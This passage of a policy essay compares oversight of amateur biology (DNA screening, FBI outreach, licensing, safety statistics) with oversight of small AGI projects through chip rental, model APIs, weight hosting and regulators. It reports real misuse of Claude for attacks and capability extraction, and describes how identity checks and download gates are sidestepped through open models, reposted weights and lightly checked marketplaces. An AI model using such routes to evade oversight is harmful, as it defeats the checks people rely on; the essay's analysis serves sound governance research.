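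In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). Member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. It asks suppliers to verify the identity of whoever places each order and to have customers update their details every 18 months.

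A national law can have effects abroad. American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the whole American market could affect about half of all orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell there. They also warn that badly designed rules could protect large suppliers from smaller rivals, because large suppliers can more easily afford to comply. Small AGI projects make the same complaint about AI regulation.

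### Renting chips

For a team that trains its own model, the closest equivalent of a DNA supplier is a company that rents out chips. Large cloud companies typically ask new customers for a payment card and a phone number. They check customers against sanctions lists, and their terms forbid illegal and abusive use. New customers can often rent only a few of the most powerful chips, or none until they ask. These limits mainly protect the company from unpaid bills and from thieves who use stolen cards to mine cryptocurrency.

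Smaller marketplaces let people rent out spare machines to strangers, and some accept cryptocurrency. To rent computing power, a small AGI project would probably have to do little more than fill out a form and wait briefly. If it wanted hundreds of chips for a month, it would have to talk to a salesperson, who would care more about whether it could pay than about its plans for the model.

Governments have considered asking for more, mostly because of foreign rivals, and the US measures described here were not designed to find small domestic teams. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement. In May 2025 the department warned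 chip-rental companies that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer from a country such as China was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend export controls to chips rented remotely.

California came closer with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, ask about the customer's business purpose, and be able to shut the work down. But it covered only models far too expensive for a small team to train, as do the laws that California and New York later passed.

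Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had made the general case in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Banks must know who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and they wanted similar duties for cloud companies whose customers train the most advanced models. A cloud company can cut off access at any time, which gives this approach an advantage over controls on chip sales, since a manufacturer cannot take back a chip it has sold.

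Cloud companies know much less about an order than DNA companies do. A DNA order contains the full design of the product, while a chip rental specifies a number of machines and a length of time. The cloud company can use these to estimate the total amount of computing, but not to predict what the model will learn. To find that out, it would have to inspect the customer's code and data, which business customers pay it to keep confidential.

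### Selling access to a model

Companies that let customers use a model over the internet see much more, because each request passes through their computers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have rules against dangerous uses and use software to look for violations. They can block a request or close an account, and staff investigate some serious cases. This is fairly similar to DNA screening, in which suppliers also check the content and the customer, and a person reviews the difficult cases.

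Identity checks have become more common. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking for a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted to build on some of its most advanced models. In February 2026 it introduced a scheme that gives verified security professionals easier access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. Companies make these checks mainly under their own policies and frontier commitments, and no general law requires them to identify everyone who uses a model.

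Customers can lie to an AI company too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had posed as a legitimate security firm and used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities for their own models. Anthropic detected both campaigns, but only after the people behind them had made considerable use of Claude.

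A small AGI project that uses a closed model as a programming assistant may have to show identification, and would have requests refused if its work looked like hacking. It might also run into a rule unrelated to safety, since Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. To a team that already thinks the large companies want to control AGI, a safety check from the same companies could look like another way to keep out competitors. The team can avoid both by using an open model, either on its own machine or through a hosting company such as Featherless AI. Hosting companies may check identity and use less strictly.

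### Hosting weights and code

Hugging Face lets people with an ordinary account publish model weights. It scans files for malicious code, responds to complaints and can restrict or remove a model, as it did with GPT-4chan. Developers can also ask people to give their names and agree to terms before downloading a model. The developer, not Hugging Face, decides whether to do this and whom to approve.

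A check at the first download is easy to bypass once somebody has shared a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week anyone could get the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta asked people to fill in a form to download later versions but allowed redistribution, and Nous Research and others posted copies that people could download without the form.

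European law requires hosting services to let people report illegal content and to explain removals. These rules have little effect on a model that is dangerous but legal. American hosts must deal with copyright complaints, but they have no general duty to test a model's abilities before publishing it.

Commercial pressure can be more effective than either. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models made to imitate real people after its payment processors objected to some of its content. Neither the models' makers nor the site's users had agreed to the processors' rules. In July, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, so the ban made them harder to find in one place but did not remove them from circulation.

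Code hosts check even less. GitHub asks a new user for little more than an email address, and its rules allow research on malicious software and security flaws. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's code for attacking Microsoft Exchange email servers, which criminals were then attacking around the world. Some security researchers objected that Microsoft owned both GitHub and Exchange. GitHub then revised its policy to protect such research explicitly, but kept the right to restrict code used in active attacks.

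A small AGI project would therefore face almost no screening when it published a self-modifying agent, unless the agent contained malware or somebody complained. Any takedown would come after publication, and everyone who had already cloned the code would still have a complete copy. Removing a program as widely copied as Hermes from GitHub would mainly make it harder for new users to find and for developers to work on together.

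### Why supplier checks are weaker for software

DNA suppliers could start with governments' existing lists of dangerous pathogens while researchers worked on the difficult question of which sequences to screen for. An American advisory board reported in 2006 that scientists did not agree on how to define these sequences, and a National Academies study concluded in 2010 that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

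No agreed list of dangerous training runs exists. Training compute shows how large a run is, but relying on it alone is a bit like screening DNA orders by length. A company that rents out chips could ask what the model is for, but "a general assistant" would be an honest answer from both a harmless project and a dangerous one. Tests for dangerous abilities are more informative, but they come after at least some of the training, when the customer has already received most of what it paid for.

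Biologists who want a new design usually have to place another order, which gives the supplier another chance to notice a problem. A developer who has downloaded an open model can run, alter and copy it indefinitely without asking anyone. The comparison isn't perfect, because engineered bacteria also copy themselves, but growing more of them doesn't give the biologist a new design.

A growing number of teams also have hardware that can do useful work. Hermes 4.3 has 36 billion weights. At half a byte per weight, a common way of compressing a model, they take up

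36 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes = 18 gigabytes

This fits on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The owner can buy the card from an ordinary shop and use it for years.

Benchtop synthesisers raise the same difficulty in biology, which the new American policy addresses by putting the check inside the machine. An AI chip could in principle include a similar check. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. That could help catch smugglers, but nobody can tell from a chip's location what it is computing. A chip that approved each job would be much harder to design, and it would not affect the graphics cards people already own.

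### What a few large suppliers could still do

Supporters of supplier checks can reply that ambitious AI work still depends on a few companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have well over half of the cloud market, Nvidia makes most of the chips, and most developers look for models and code on Hugging Face and GitHub. Five DNA companies started a common protocol, so a few AI suppliers could do the same without waiting for Congress.

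This argument is convincing for very large training runs, but much less so for small teams. A run that crosses the American legal thresholds needs tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and few companies could supply them without noticing. A small team with a million dollars could rent about 700 chips for a month, and Nvidia sells AI chips by the million. If companies controlling 99.9 percent of a million chips refused the team, the remaining 1,000 would still be enough for its run. The team might struggle to rent enough of them at once, but the checks would still need to be almost universal to stop it.

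Hosting sites have more influence over what happens next. A team can publish weights on its own website, but fewer people will find them there, and projects like Nous Research want as many users as possible. Hugging Face could run standard safety tests on models that are becoming popular and show the results next to the download button. It could also ask a developer for test results before promoting a new model on its front page. Both measures allow open publication, so they should cause less resentment than a ban. Neither would stop someone who only wants to run the model privately.

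More checks would also cause trouble for harmless customers. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 small AI customers, ten of them with dangerous projects. If a check catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, about 1,000 of the 1,009 customers it flags will be harmless. If each review takes half an hour, staff would spend about 500 hours on them. Amazon could afford that, but a small competitor perhaps could not. Some harmless customers would also lose days of work.

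The burden would fall more heavily on independent programmers than on large companies and universities, which have lawyers, official email addresses and a history with the supplier. An independent programmer may have none of these, and may live in a country whose identity documents the supplier does not accept. The ban on home deliveries had the same effect in biology, creating difficulties for people simply because they worked at home.

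Mehlman and colleagues suggest a fairer way to check amateurs. Buyers of biological materials could obtain a licence, perhaps from a consortium of community laboratories. The idea comes from American ham radio, in which licensed volunteers examine newcomers under government supervision. Online groups of open-source AI developers could likewise vouch for independent teams, and cloud companies could accept that endorsement in place of a company registration or university address. A team that distrusts Google might accept a check by people who share its belief in open AI. The group would need a way to withdraw its approval, and suppliers would need to offer an appeal, which DNA customers did not have under the 2010 guidance.

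## Contact with police and regulators

Police officers and regulators can approach even an amateur who never applies for a grant, enters a contest or orders custom DNA. In the United States, the FBI began approaching amateurs early, and its first encounter with home biology went badly.

### From raids to outreach

In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist and professor in Buffalo, New York, called emergency services because his wife had died in the night. The responders noticed Petri dishes and laboratory equipment, which he used for art about biotechnology. FBI agents sealed off the house and investigated him for bioterrorism. His wife had died of heart failure and his bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge dismissed the case in April 2008.

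Mehlman and colleagues write that agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008. The 2008 raid was probably on the laboratory of Victor Deeb, a retired chemist in Marlborough, Massachusetts, and the FBI seems not to have been involved. According to Reason's *Perfectly Sane Scientist Apprehended*, Deeb called the fire department about a burning air conditioner. Officials found hundreds of chemicals in his basement, kept him out of his home for three days and dismantled the laboratory. The state's environmental department found no biological or radiological risk. A town official thought Deeb had "crossed a line somewhere" but did not cite him.

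Some hobbyists concluded from the case that they should distrust the government. In *Home science under attack*, Thompson told readers of Make magazine's website that "the government is not our friend" and that he would demand a warrant if police came to his door. Someone with this view is unlikely to call an official when an experiment goes wrong.

The FBI had already begun to change its approach. In 2006 it set up a directorate for weapons of mass destruction, which later ran a synthetic biology outreach programme under Edward You, a molecular biologist by training. Each of the bureau's 56 field offices had at least one specially trained agent, called a coordinator, whom local laboratories could contact. In 2009 the FBI began sponsoring iGEM and sending observers to amateur biologists' meetings and laboratories. In 2010 Jason Bobe of DIYbio.org joked about how many people on its mailing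 list worked in law enforcement.

The contact had practical benefits for both sides. The bureau helped Genspace deal with New York's fire and health authorities, and a fire officer who already knows what a community laboratory is will be less alarmed to find one. Rough notes from a July 2011 meeting (diyhpl.us, 2011) record that "mac & daniel", presumably Mackenzie Cowell and Daniel Grushkin, had attended a training event for 200 agents the year before. The notes also mention an FBI case about someone working in an apartment with lentiviruses, which biologists use to carry genes into cells. The local prosecutor declined to bring charges. The one-line entry gives too little detail to judge how dangerous the work was.

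### The 2012 gathering

In June 2012 the FBI paid for more than 30 amateur biologists, from countries including Denmark, France, Germany and Indonesia, to travel to a hotel in Walnut Creek, California. Charisius, Friebe and Karberg (2013), in *Becoming biohackers*, describe hesitating in the lobby over whether to tell the FBI about their own two years of experiments.

The FBI agents were friendly. In a transcript on diyhpl.us, one tells the audience, "We view you as partners." Another agent said the last thing the bureau wanted was more regulation. In *DIYbio and the “New FBI”*, Scroggins recalls agents saying that the old FBI broke down doors, while the new one collected information and wanted to get to know people.

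The FBI agents also wanted community biologists to report one another. In one training scenario, a fictional biohacker called Deb smuggled castor beans, the source of the poison ricin, into a community laboratory and argued aggressively about politics. The agents advised reporting her. On the next slide, she had left the laboratory to work secretly at home, where she experimented with pathogens and toxins until her arrest. When someone asked whether the FBI had ever come across a real Deb, Nathaniel Head, the agent who organised the workshop, said no.

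Rüdiger Trojok, a German biohacker, compared the reporting policy to the methods of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. He accepted other forms of oversight, however. He and Lisa Thalheim had drafted rules that included moratoria on some experiments, a registration system and voluntary peer inspections of laboratories. Some people at a 2011 meeting in London had found even these rules too restrictive. Trojok was willing to open his laboratory to other biohackers, but he did not want to inform on them to the police.

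### Early warning and police influence

The FBI's main argument for outreach is that experts notice trouble before officials do. Edward You of the FBI said in the Combating Terrorism Center's interview *A View from the CT Foxhole* that the do-it-yourself laboratories had produced "no identified threats" but had helped the bureau see where the technology was heading. He said that scientists had flagged gene editing as a concern more than two years earlier. He was referring to scientists in general, so amateurs may deserve only some of the credit.

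This is decent evidence that the FBI learned about new techniques, but much weaker evidence that it could find dangerous people. There may have been none to find, but someone planning an attack would have had good reason to avoid a laboratory whose organisers were known to talk to the FBI.

Megan Palmer, a biosecurity researcher at Stanford, told Vice she thought the relationship between the FBI and community biologists was going well. But she said it had not yet faced a "triggering event", such as an outbreak that people blamed on biologists, or a discovery that the FBI had been watching them too closely. The FBI had helped support a fellowship programme that Palmer directed, so she was not entirely an outsider.

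Critics could reasonably object that a police agency was shaping a citizens' movement. The FBI paid for a gathering that community biologists could not have afforded, and it chose the scenarios they discussed. The FBI's Edward You credited the bureau's engagement with helping the community develop its code of ethics. *About DIYbio.org*, the organization's own history, does not mention the FBI in its account of the congresses that drafted the codes.

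Outside the sessions in Walnut Creek, the guests discussed how to work with or around the FBI and how to find landlords and insurers. DIYbio.org had other contacts with government. Bobe testified before a presidential bioethics commission in September 2010, and the commission called collaborations like DIYbio "commendable" in its report that December.

Both accounts seem right to me, because the same money bought both trust and influence. Having somebody else pay can reduce the influence. In 2017, for example, the private funder Open Philanthropy gave Genspace $15,000 for travel to a meeting between community biologists and the FBI.

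### Four countries

American amateurs knew the FBI best, but elsewhere the main contact was a health or safety regulator. The interviews that Eireiner held in Canada, Britain and Germany also covered these relationships. The laws differ as much as the relationships do:

| Country | Engineering a harmless organism outside an institution | Contact with officials |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | No licence needed; work with human pathogens from Risk Group 2 upwards needs one | The health agency organises meetings and keeps in touch |
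| Britain | Lawful only on premises notified to the safety regulator | The regulator answers questions but rarely makes the first approach |
| Germany | Lawful only in a registered or licensed facility | State agencies oversee laboratories, and amateurs often don't know whom to ask |
| United States | No federal licence needed for work without federal funding | The FBI seeks people out, and the FDA has issued warnings |

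The Public Health Agency of Canada hosted national summits for community biologists in 2016 and 2020. One participant thought the agency had called the first summit partly to find out how much of a threat community biologists were. The agency invited groups to present their work, stayed in contact afterwards and added no new rules. Of the three groups Eireiner interviewed, the Canadians were the most positive about their regulator. This was partly because regulation was light, and one of them praised the agency because "they didn't add more regulations". The agency also meets Canadian iGEM teams to answer their questions.

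Britain's Health and Safety Executive has no regular contact with amateur biologists and relies on outsiders, such as academics who study them, for information. Most of Eireiner's British interviewees had never heard from a regulator. The few who had were pleased with how fast it replied, and one considered its guidance on genetic modification far more detailed than anything in America. When the regulator was reviewing its rules after Brexit, an official spent an evening at a community laboratory. An organiser said the official was "not scared" on leaving.

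In Germany, "licensing" covers several procedures. A laboratory doing the lowest-risk genetic engineering must notify the state authorities, while riskier work needs prior approval. Every genetic engineering laboratory needs a qualified project leader and someone responsible for biosafety. In 2017 the federal consumer protection office warned that people who used genetic engineering kits outside such a laboratory could be fined up to €50,000.

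Most of Eireiner's German interviewees accepted these rules, and several said they did not need genetic modification for their projects. Many had thought carefully about accidents and misuse, and some volunteered long lists of things that could go wrong. Their main complaint was the cost of equipping a compliant laboratory.

### What the FDA and California did

In November 2017, soon after The Odin and Ascendance Biomedical posted videos online of self-experimenters injecting themselves, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Information About Self-Administration of Gene Therapy*. It warned that selling gene therapies for self-administration, or kits for making them, was illegal.

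The FDA's warning concerned sellers. Zettler points out in *Decoding FDA's Statement on DIY Gene Therapies* that the agency did not say self-experimenters were breaking the law. It also declined to identify the products it meant. MIT Technology Review's *Biohackers Disregard FDA Warning on DIY Gene Therapy* reported that executives at both companies thought they might be the target but had not heard from the agency. In 2023, Mehlman and colleagues found that the FDA had taken no enforcement action against any particular amateur.

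California's law was a direct response to Jo Zayner's self-injection. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 180* in July 2019. Under the *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (FindLaw), anyone selling a gene therapy kit in the state must say that it is not for self-administration, both on the package label and in a website notice that customers will see before they buy.

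Complying with the law costs a seller almost nothing and might stop a naive customer from hurting themselves. It would not have stopped Zayner, who made the injected material and knew what it was. According to a report cited by Mehlman and colleagues, no product then on sale met the law's definition of a kit.

### What the comparison can show about licensing

The comparison shows that community biology can survive strict rules. German groups stayed active, mostly by organising online and choosing projects that needed no genetic engineering. Britain had fewer groups than Germany, but its organisers blamed rent, shortages of volunteers and the pandemic more than the law. People can also get on with regulators under very different sets of rules, if the regulators answer their questions.

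But Eireiner's 23 interviewees were mostly well-connected people whom she met through events, laboratories and referrals. She would probably have missed a German who gave up because of the licensing rules, or who edits genes secretly in a flat. The interviewees' contentment is therefore poor evidence of how much the rules discouraged other people.

The comparison can't show whether licensing prevents accidents, because nobody has comparable incident figures for the four countries. Even a perfect record would reveal little with so few laboratories. Suppose a country has ten community laboratories for ten years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. The chance of no accident at all is

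(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If licensing halved the risk, the chance of a clean record would rise to about 95 percent. An observer would most likely see a clean record with or without licensing, and so could not tell whether it had helped.

### Amateur radio

A state can require a licence without running the whole licensing system. Anyone who wants to transmit on America's amateur radio bands must pass an examination, but other amateurs write the questions and give the tests. Mehlman and colleagues describe volunteer coordinators who work under agreements with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which grants the licences and can revoke them.

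The entry-level test has 35 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as radio rules, electrical safety and operating practice. All the possible questions are public, so beginners can study them for free. The test costs little and the examiners are hobbyists too, which should matter to people who distrust officials. Newcomers must pass it before they can transmit alone.

Amateur radio licensing works partly because unlicensed operators are easy to catch. They have to transmit, and other amateurs can hear the signal, locate it and report it. Someone engineering bacteria in a kitchen or training a model on a rented machine cannot be detected this way. The radio licence also covers the person rather than each project. A similar AI licence could confirm that a developer knows how to isolate an agent and test a model, but the examiners would not see what the developer built afterwards.

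Open-source developers could run such an examination, but people would need a reason to take it, as radio amateurs do because a licence gives them access to the radio bands. A law could require the licence to rent many chips or to release an agent above a certain level of ability. Without a law, the examiners would depend on cloud companies or funders to give licence holders better terms.

### Government services for small AI developers

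Three public bodies are the most obvious contacts for an AI team, and they have different powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works through voluntary agreements. The Commerce Department created it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The UK AI Security Institute is a research body and cannot give developers orders. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator that can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them.

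**Guidance** is the easiest to get. The American centre is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, whose framework for managing AI risks is free and voluntary. In January 2025 the centre's predecessor published draft advice on preventing misuse of powerful models, and in January 2026 the centre asked the public how developers should secure AI agents. The European Commission opened a service desk in October 2025 to answer questions about the AI Act. The desk can help a team find out whether the law applies to it, but not whether its agent is likely to escape.

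**Testing** is harder to obtain. The American and British bodies have concentrated on leading companies' models and on prominent foreign ones such as DeepSeek's, which is a sensible use of scarce experts. Neither appears to review every small team's work on request. The British institute comes closest with Inspect, its free testing software, which a team can download without contacting the institute. The institute also pays for outside research. Its Alignment Project, announced in July 2025, offered grants of up to £1 million for work on keeping AI systems under control, though not for building AGI.

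European law also gives small companies an incentive to contact regulators. Member states must set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under an authority's supervision. Small companies generally get free, priority access. If they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, they cannot be fined under the AI Act, though they remain liable for damage to other people. Community biologists never had an offer quite like this. However, places are limited, and the sandboxes suit a company preparing a medical product better than a small team trying to build AGI.

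**Reporting channels** are mostly for concerns about large developers. In November 2025 the AI Office opened a tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches by providers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires a state office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Both channels follow the scope of laws that mostly exempt small teams, so a volunteer worried about a friend's self-modifying agent may find that neither covers the case.

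### Whom a hostile team would talk to

A team that distrusts the state would probably begin with Inspect, because it can download the software without revealing its plans. If it wanted to talk to someone, the UK AI Security Institute would be a better choice than the EU's AI Office, since the institute has technical staff and cannot issue fines. But the word "security" in the institute's name, which replaced "safety" in February 2025, may put off people who fear surveillance. An American team might also worry about what a foreign government would share with the US government.

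Trojok's reaction suggests that an intermediary would do better than any of them. A respected open-source developer or a university researcher could take a question to an agency without naming the team. The intermediary would need to promise in writing what they would keep private and what they would have to report. The agency would need to offer something the team wanted, as the FBI did when it helped Genspace with the fire department, and free expert testing would be the obvious choice.

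The agency would also have to seek out developers, as the FBI and the Canadian health agency did with biologists, rather than wait for them to fill in a form. An AI official could attend the annual AGI conference, join the online groups where developers of agents meet, and give each community a named person to call. A few specialists could do this for less than it costs to test one large company's model in depth, although they would reach only teams that appear in public.

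### Bans and the fear of driving projects underground

Mehlman and colleagues think the most important advantage of self-governance is that it makes experimenters less likely to go underground, where they would take risks with less chance of anyone noticing. Eireiner's interviews give this some support. Canadians talked casually about their home laboratories, while some people in Britain and Germany avoided the subject. The interviews can't show whether strict laws made home experimenters in those two countries quieter or whether there are fewer of them.

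The same worry applies to the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would cover systems with certain traits however little computing power their developers used. A small team could respond by making its code private, using pseudonyms or moving abroad. It would then stop asking for advice, and volunteers who had spotted problems in its public code would no longer be able to see the code. People who already believe that governments and large companies want to monopolise AGI might take the ban as proof.

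But secrecy is expensive for many of these projects. OpenBGI is looking for investors and partners, Nous Research wants users, and a decentralised training run needs strangers to lend it chips. A ban would make all of that much harder, and some developers would obey it simply because it was the law. The danger left after a ban depends on how many teams stop and how much more dangerous the rest become. If a share *s* of equally dangerous teams stop, and each remaining team becomes *k* times as dangerous in hiding, the remaining danger is

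(1 − *s*) × *k*

times what it was before. If 80 percent of teams stop, the ban reduces the danger unless hidden teams are more than five times as dangerous. If only half stop, twice as dangerous is enough to cancel the benefit. Nobody knows either number, and the teams that stop may be the ones that posed little danger to begin with.

Voluntary contact has the opposite weakness. Most people who accept an agency's invitation were already willing to listen, and a determined loner can decline without consequence. Edward You's answer was to recruit the people around the loner, so that a colleague who saw something strange would know whom to call. That could work for AI projects with contributors and online communities, but it would not find one person working alone with several AI agents.

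Enforcing a ban would also depend on those colleagues, because officials could not search every computer that might hold an open model. But colleagues may hesitate to call if the likely result is a raid like the one on Kurtz's house or a prison sentence for a friend. Legislators could make them more willing to call by protecting people who report themselves early and stop work, as the European sandboxes protect companies that follow the rules in good faith. Legislators would have to settle those terms before a ban took effect. Otherwise, a team that had already told an agency about its work would have supplied the evidence against itself.

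## What the safety record shows

Community biologists have worked for almost two decades with codes, house rules, volunteer advice and occasional visits from the FBI, and no member of the public appears to have been seriously harmed. This record is the best argument for trying similar methods on small AGI projects, but its strength depends on the reasons for the record.

### The incident record

In 2023 Mehlman and colleagues knew of "no reports of dangerous lapses" in community laboratories, and no serious accident in one seems to have become public since. They also knew of no serious harm from self-experiments outside the laboratories, such as Jo Zayner's.

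In 2017 health officials in Bavaria tested gene-editing kits from Zayner's company, The Odin. The kits should have contained only a harmless strain of *E. coli*, but the officials found bacteria that can cause disease, some of them resistant to several antibiotics. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control considered the risk to users low, and no one is known to have fallen ill. The manufacturer made the mistake, and no community laboratory was at fault. Still, the contamination was found only because a government laboratory tested the kits, and hobbyists could have kept using them without noticing.

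Two American cases are more alarming, but they were secret commercial operations with no known connection to community biology, so they are not evidence that its norms failed. In December 2022 an official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory with nearly a thousand mice and containers labeled with the names of pathogens. The company behind it sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. Early in 2026 police and FBI agents searched a house in Las Vegas that they linked to the same operator, and removed more suspected biological material. These cases do show that someone can run a biological laboratory in an American town without the authorities knowing, which is a reason for caution about any safety record that depends on people hearing of accidents.

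### Is self-governance enough?

In *DIYbio*, Kuiken argues that critics overestimate what amateurs can do and underestimate their ethics. His best example is Genspace, which recruited outside advisers from universities, government and industry in December 2011. They answered safety questions, reviewed some projects and checked that the laboratory followed NIH's guidelines. Kuiken was not a neutral judge, because he worked at the Wilson Center, which helped to launch the volunteer advice service that he also praises. His first claim also weakens the evidence for his second, because if amateurs could not do much, their ethics had not yet been seriously tested.

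Mehlman and colleagues also consider the present arrangements adequate, but they credit self-governance only in part. They think community laboratories supervise their members satisfactorily, but also that federal agencies deal effectively with products that reach the market, that the FBI watches for bioterrorism, and that most people working at home lack the skill to handle dangerous pathogens. They limit their verdict to the present, because better equipment or new editing techniques could lead people to try ambitious experiments they can't control, which could do as much damage if they failed as if they worked.

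Others wanted firmer rules. Mehlman and colleagues quote Landrain and colleagues, who wrote that the movement still needed "an active and, above all, *binding* way" to handle safety and regulation. Thomas Landrain later lost a similar argument over project reviews at Just One Giant Lab. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan and colleagues proposed an international clearinghouse where every producer and seller of genetic sequences would have to register. Sellers would monitor their orders and check that anyone buying material open to misuse had suitable credentials, training and containment. Because the plan would put most of the burden on suppliers, it could apply to amateurs who had never heard of the community's codes.

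The presidential commission that praised DIYbio in 2010 similarly worried that private researchers were using their freedom without the norms and procedures that institutions have to encourage responsible behaviour.

These people argue that a voluntary system can work well for years and still have no way to deal with the first person who ignores it. Their argument doesn't depend on an accident having happened, and the clean safety record does little to refute it unless there is good reason to think the voluntary rules produced that record.

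### Other explanations for the clean record

Laboratory biology is hard. Jefferson and colleagues describe amateurs in Manchester who tried to compare a home-made machine for copying DNA with two other machines. The amateurs found that the hardest part was getting tiny samples into a gel with a micropipette, and the more experienced ones said this had taken them weeks to learn. Student teams had similar trouble, even with help from professors. One iGEM student planned to divide the summer between computer modelling and laboratory work, but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. A researcher who followed two other iGEM teams saw experiments fail repeatedly, partly because standard genetic parts didn't work reliably.

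Even a successful experiment may depend on skills that nobody wrote down. When Eckard Wimmer's group rebuilt poliovirus in 2002, one of the hardest steps was preparing an extract of human cells, but the published method didn't indicate how difficult it was. Jefferson and colleagues report a comparison made at a workshop they held: engineers build planes from standard parts, but that doesn't mean anyone can build and fly one.

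Training probably helped too. Most community biologists have studied science, and Jefferson and colleagues say that trained biologists tend to do the movement's more sophisticated experiments. The people most able to cause an accident had therefore often learned lab safety at a university.

Many projects also never get far enough to be dangerous, as with most of those on Just One Giant Lab during the pandemic. A group can therefore have a clean safety record because it lost its room or its volunteers, not because it was careful.

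Finally, some accidents may have gone unreported. Most community laboratories have no duty to tell NIH about an accident, and their landlord or insurer might react badly to one. Someone who cut a finger and had a fever for two days might not connect the two. A large outbreak would be much harder to miss, so under-reporting better explains the lack of reported small accidents than the lack of reported disasters.

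Looking at people whom the norms didn't restrain can help separate these explanations from the effect of norms. Zayner and Aaron Traywick ignored criticism and injected themselves in public, and some hobbyists have worked at home with no committee to stop them. If norms had been the main protection against serious harm, these people should have caused more of it. They don't seem to have, which suggests that the difficulty of the work and the use of low-risk materials protected everyone, including those who broke the norms. The comparison is weak because there were few such people and nobody kept track of them.

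The norms still deserve some credit. Professional laboratories with trained staff and strict regulations have had fatal accidents. In 2004, for example, SARS infected researchers at an institute in Beijing and spread to other people. Community laboratories have avoided such accidents mainly because they don't keep such viruses. That is partly due to laws and cost, but also to the laboratories' own custom of stopping at biosafety level 1, which they enforce themselves. Limiting what people work on has probably done more for safety than asking them to be careful.

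### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that each laboratory has the same chance *p* of a serious accident each year. The chance of seeing none in *n* laboratory-years, where one laboratory open for one year counts as one, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A statistician who wants to know how large *p* could be usually looks for the value that would leave only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

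This is the 95 percent upper bound. A thousand laboratory-years with no accident would still allow a true rate of 0.3 percent a year.

Community biology has probably not reached a thousand laboratory-years. Nobody has published a total, but Grushkin and colleagues counted at least 14 laboratories in Europe and North America in 2013, and about half of the 109 groups that Meyer found in 2020 had a laboratory. If the number of laboratories grew steadily from zero in 2009 and has stayed level since 2020, the total by the end of 2026 is roughly 600 laboratory-years. The upper bound on the rate of serious accidents is then 0.5 percent per laboratory-year. At that rate, about 55 open laboratories would have one serious accident among them every three or four years.

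The true rate could be far lower, since a very safe activity would also produce zero accidents. But the bound assumes that every serious accident becomes public. If only half do, the bound doubles to 1 percent.

The record is even less informative about rare disasters, such as an outbreak that each laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting in any year. People who want binding rules mostly worry about such events, and a few hundred laboratory-years without one are too few to show whether that worry is justified.

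A record without serious incidents would prove no more about small AGI projects than it does about community biology. If all 72 projects in the 2020 survey had run for six years without a serious incident, the upper bound on the incident rate would be 3/432, or about 0.7 percent per project per year. Even that figure would be a poor guide to next year's risk, because for most of those six years the projects would have worked with much weaker models than those now available.

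### Whether AI makes laboratory work easier

If community biology has been safe because the work is difficult, anything that makes the work easier could make it less safe, even if the norms stay the same. Several groups have tested whether AI makes the work easier.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks. The tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants worked with a type of virus common in gene therapy. Seventy-six people could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group laboratory techniques, and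 participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding against 55 percent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

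Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their success rate. Active Site, which ran the trial, emphasises the positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Both groups of participants, however, named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

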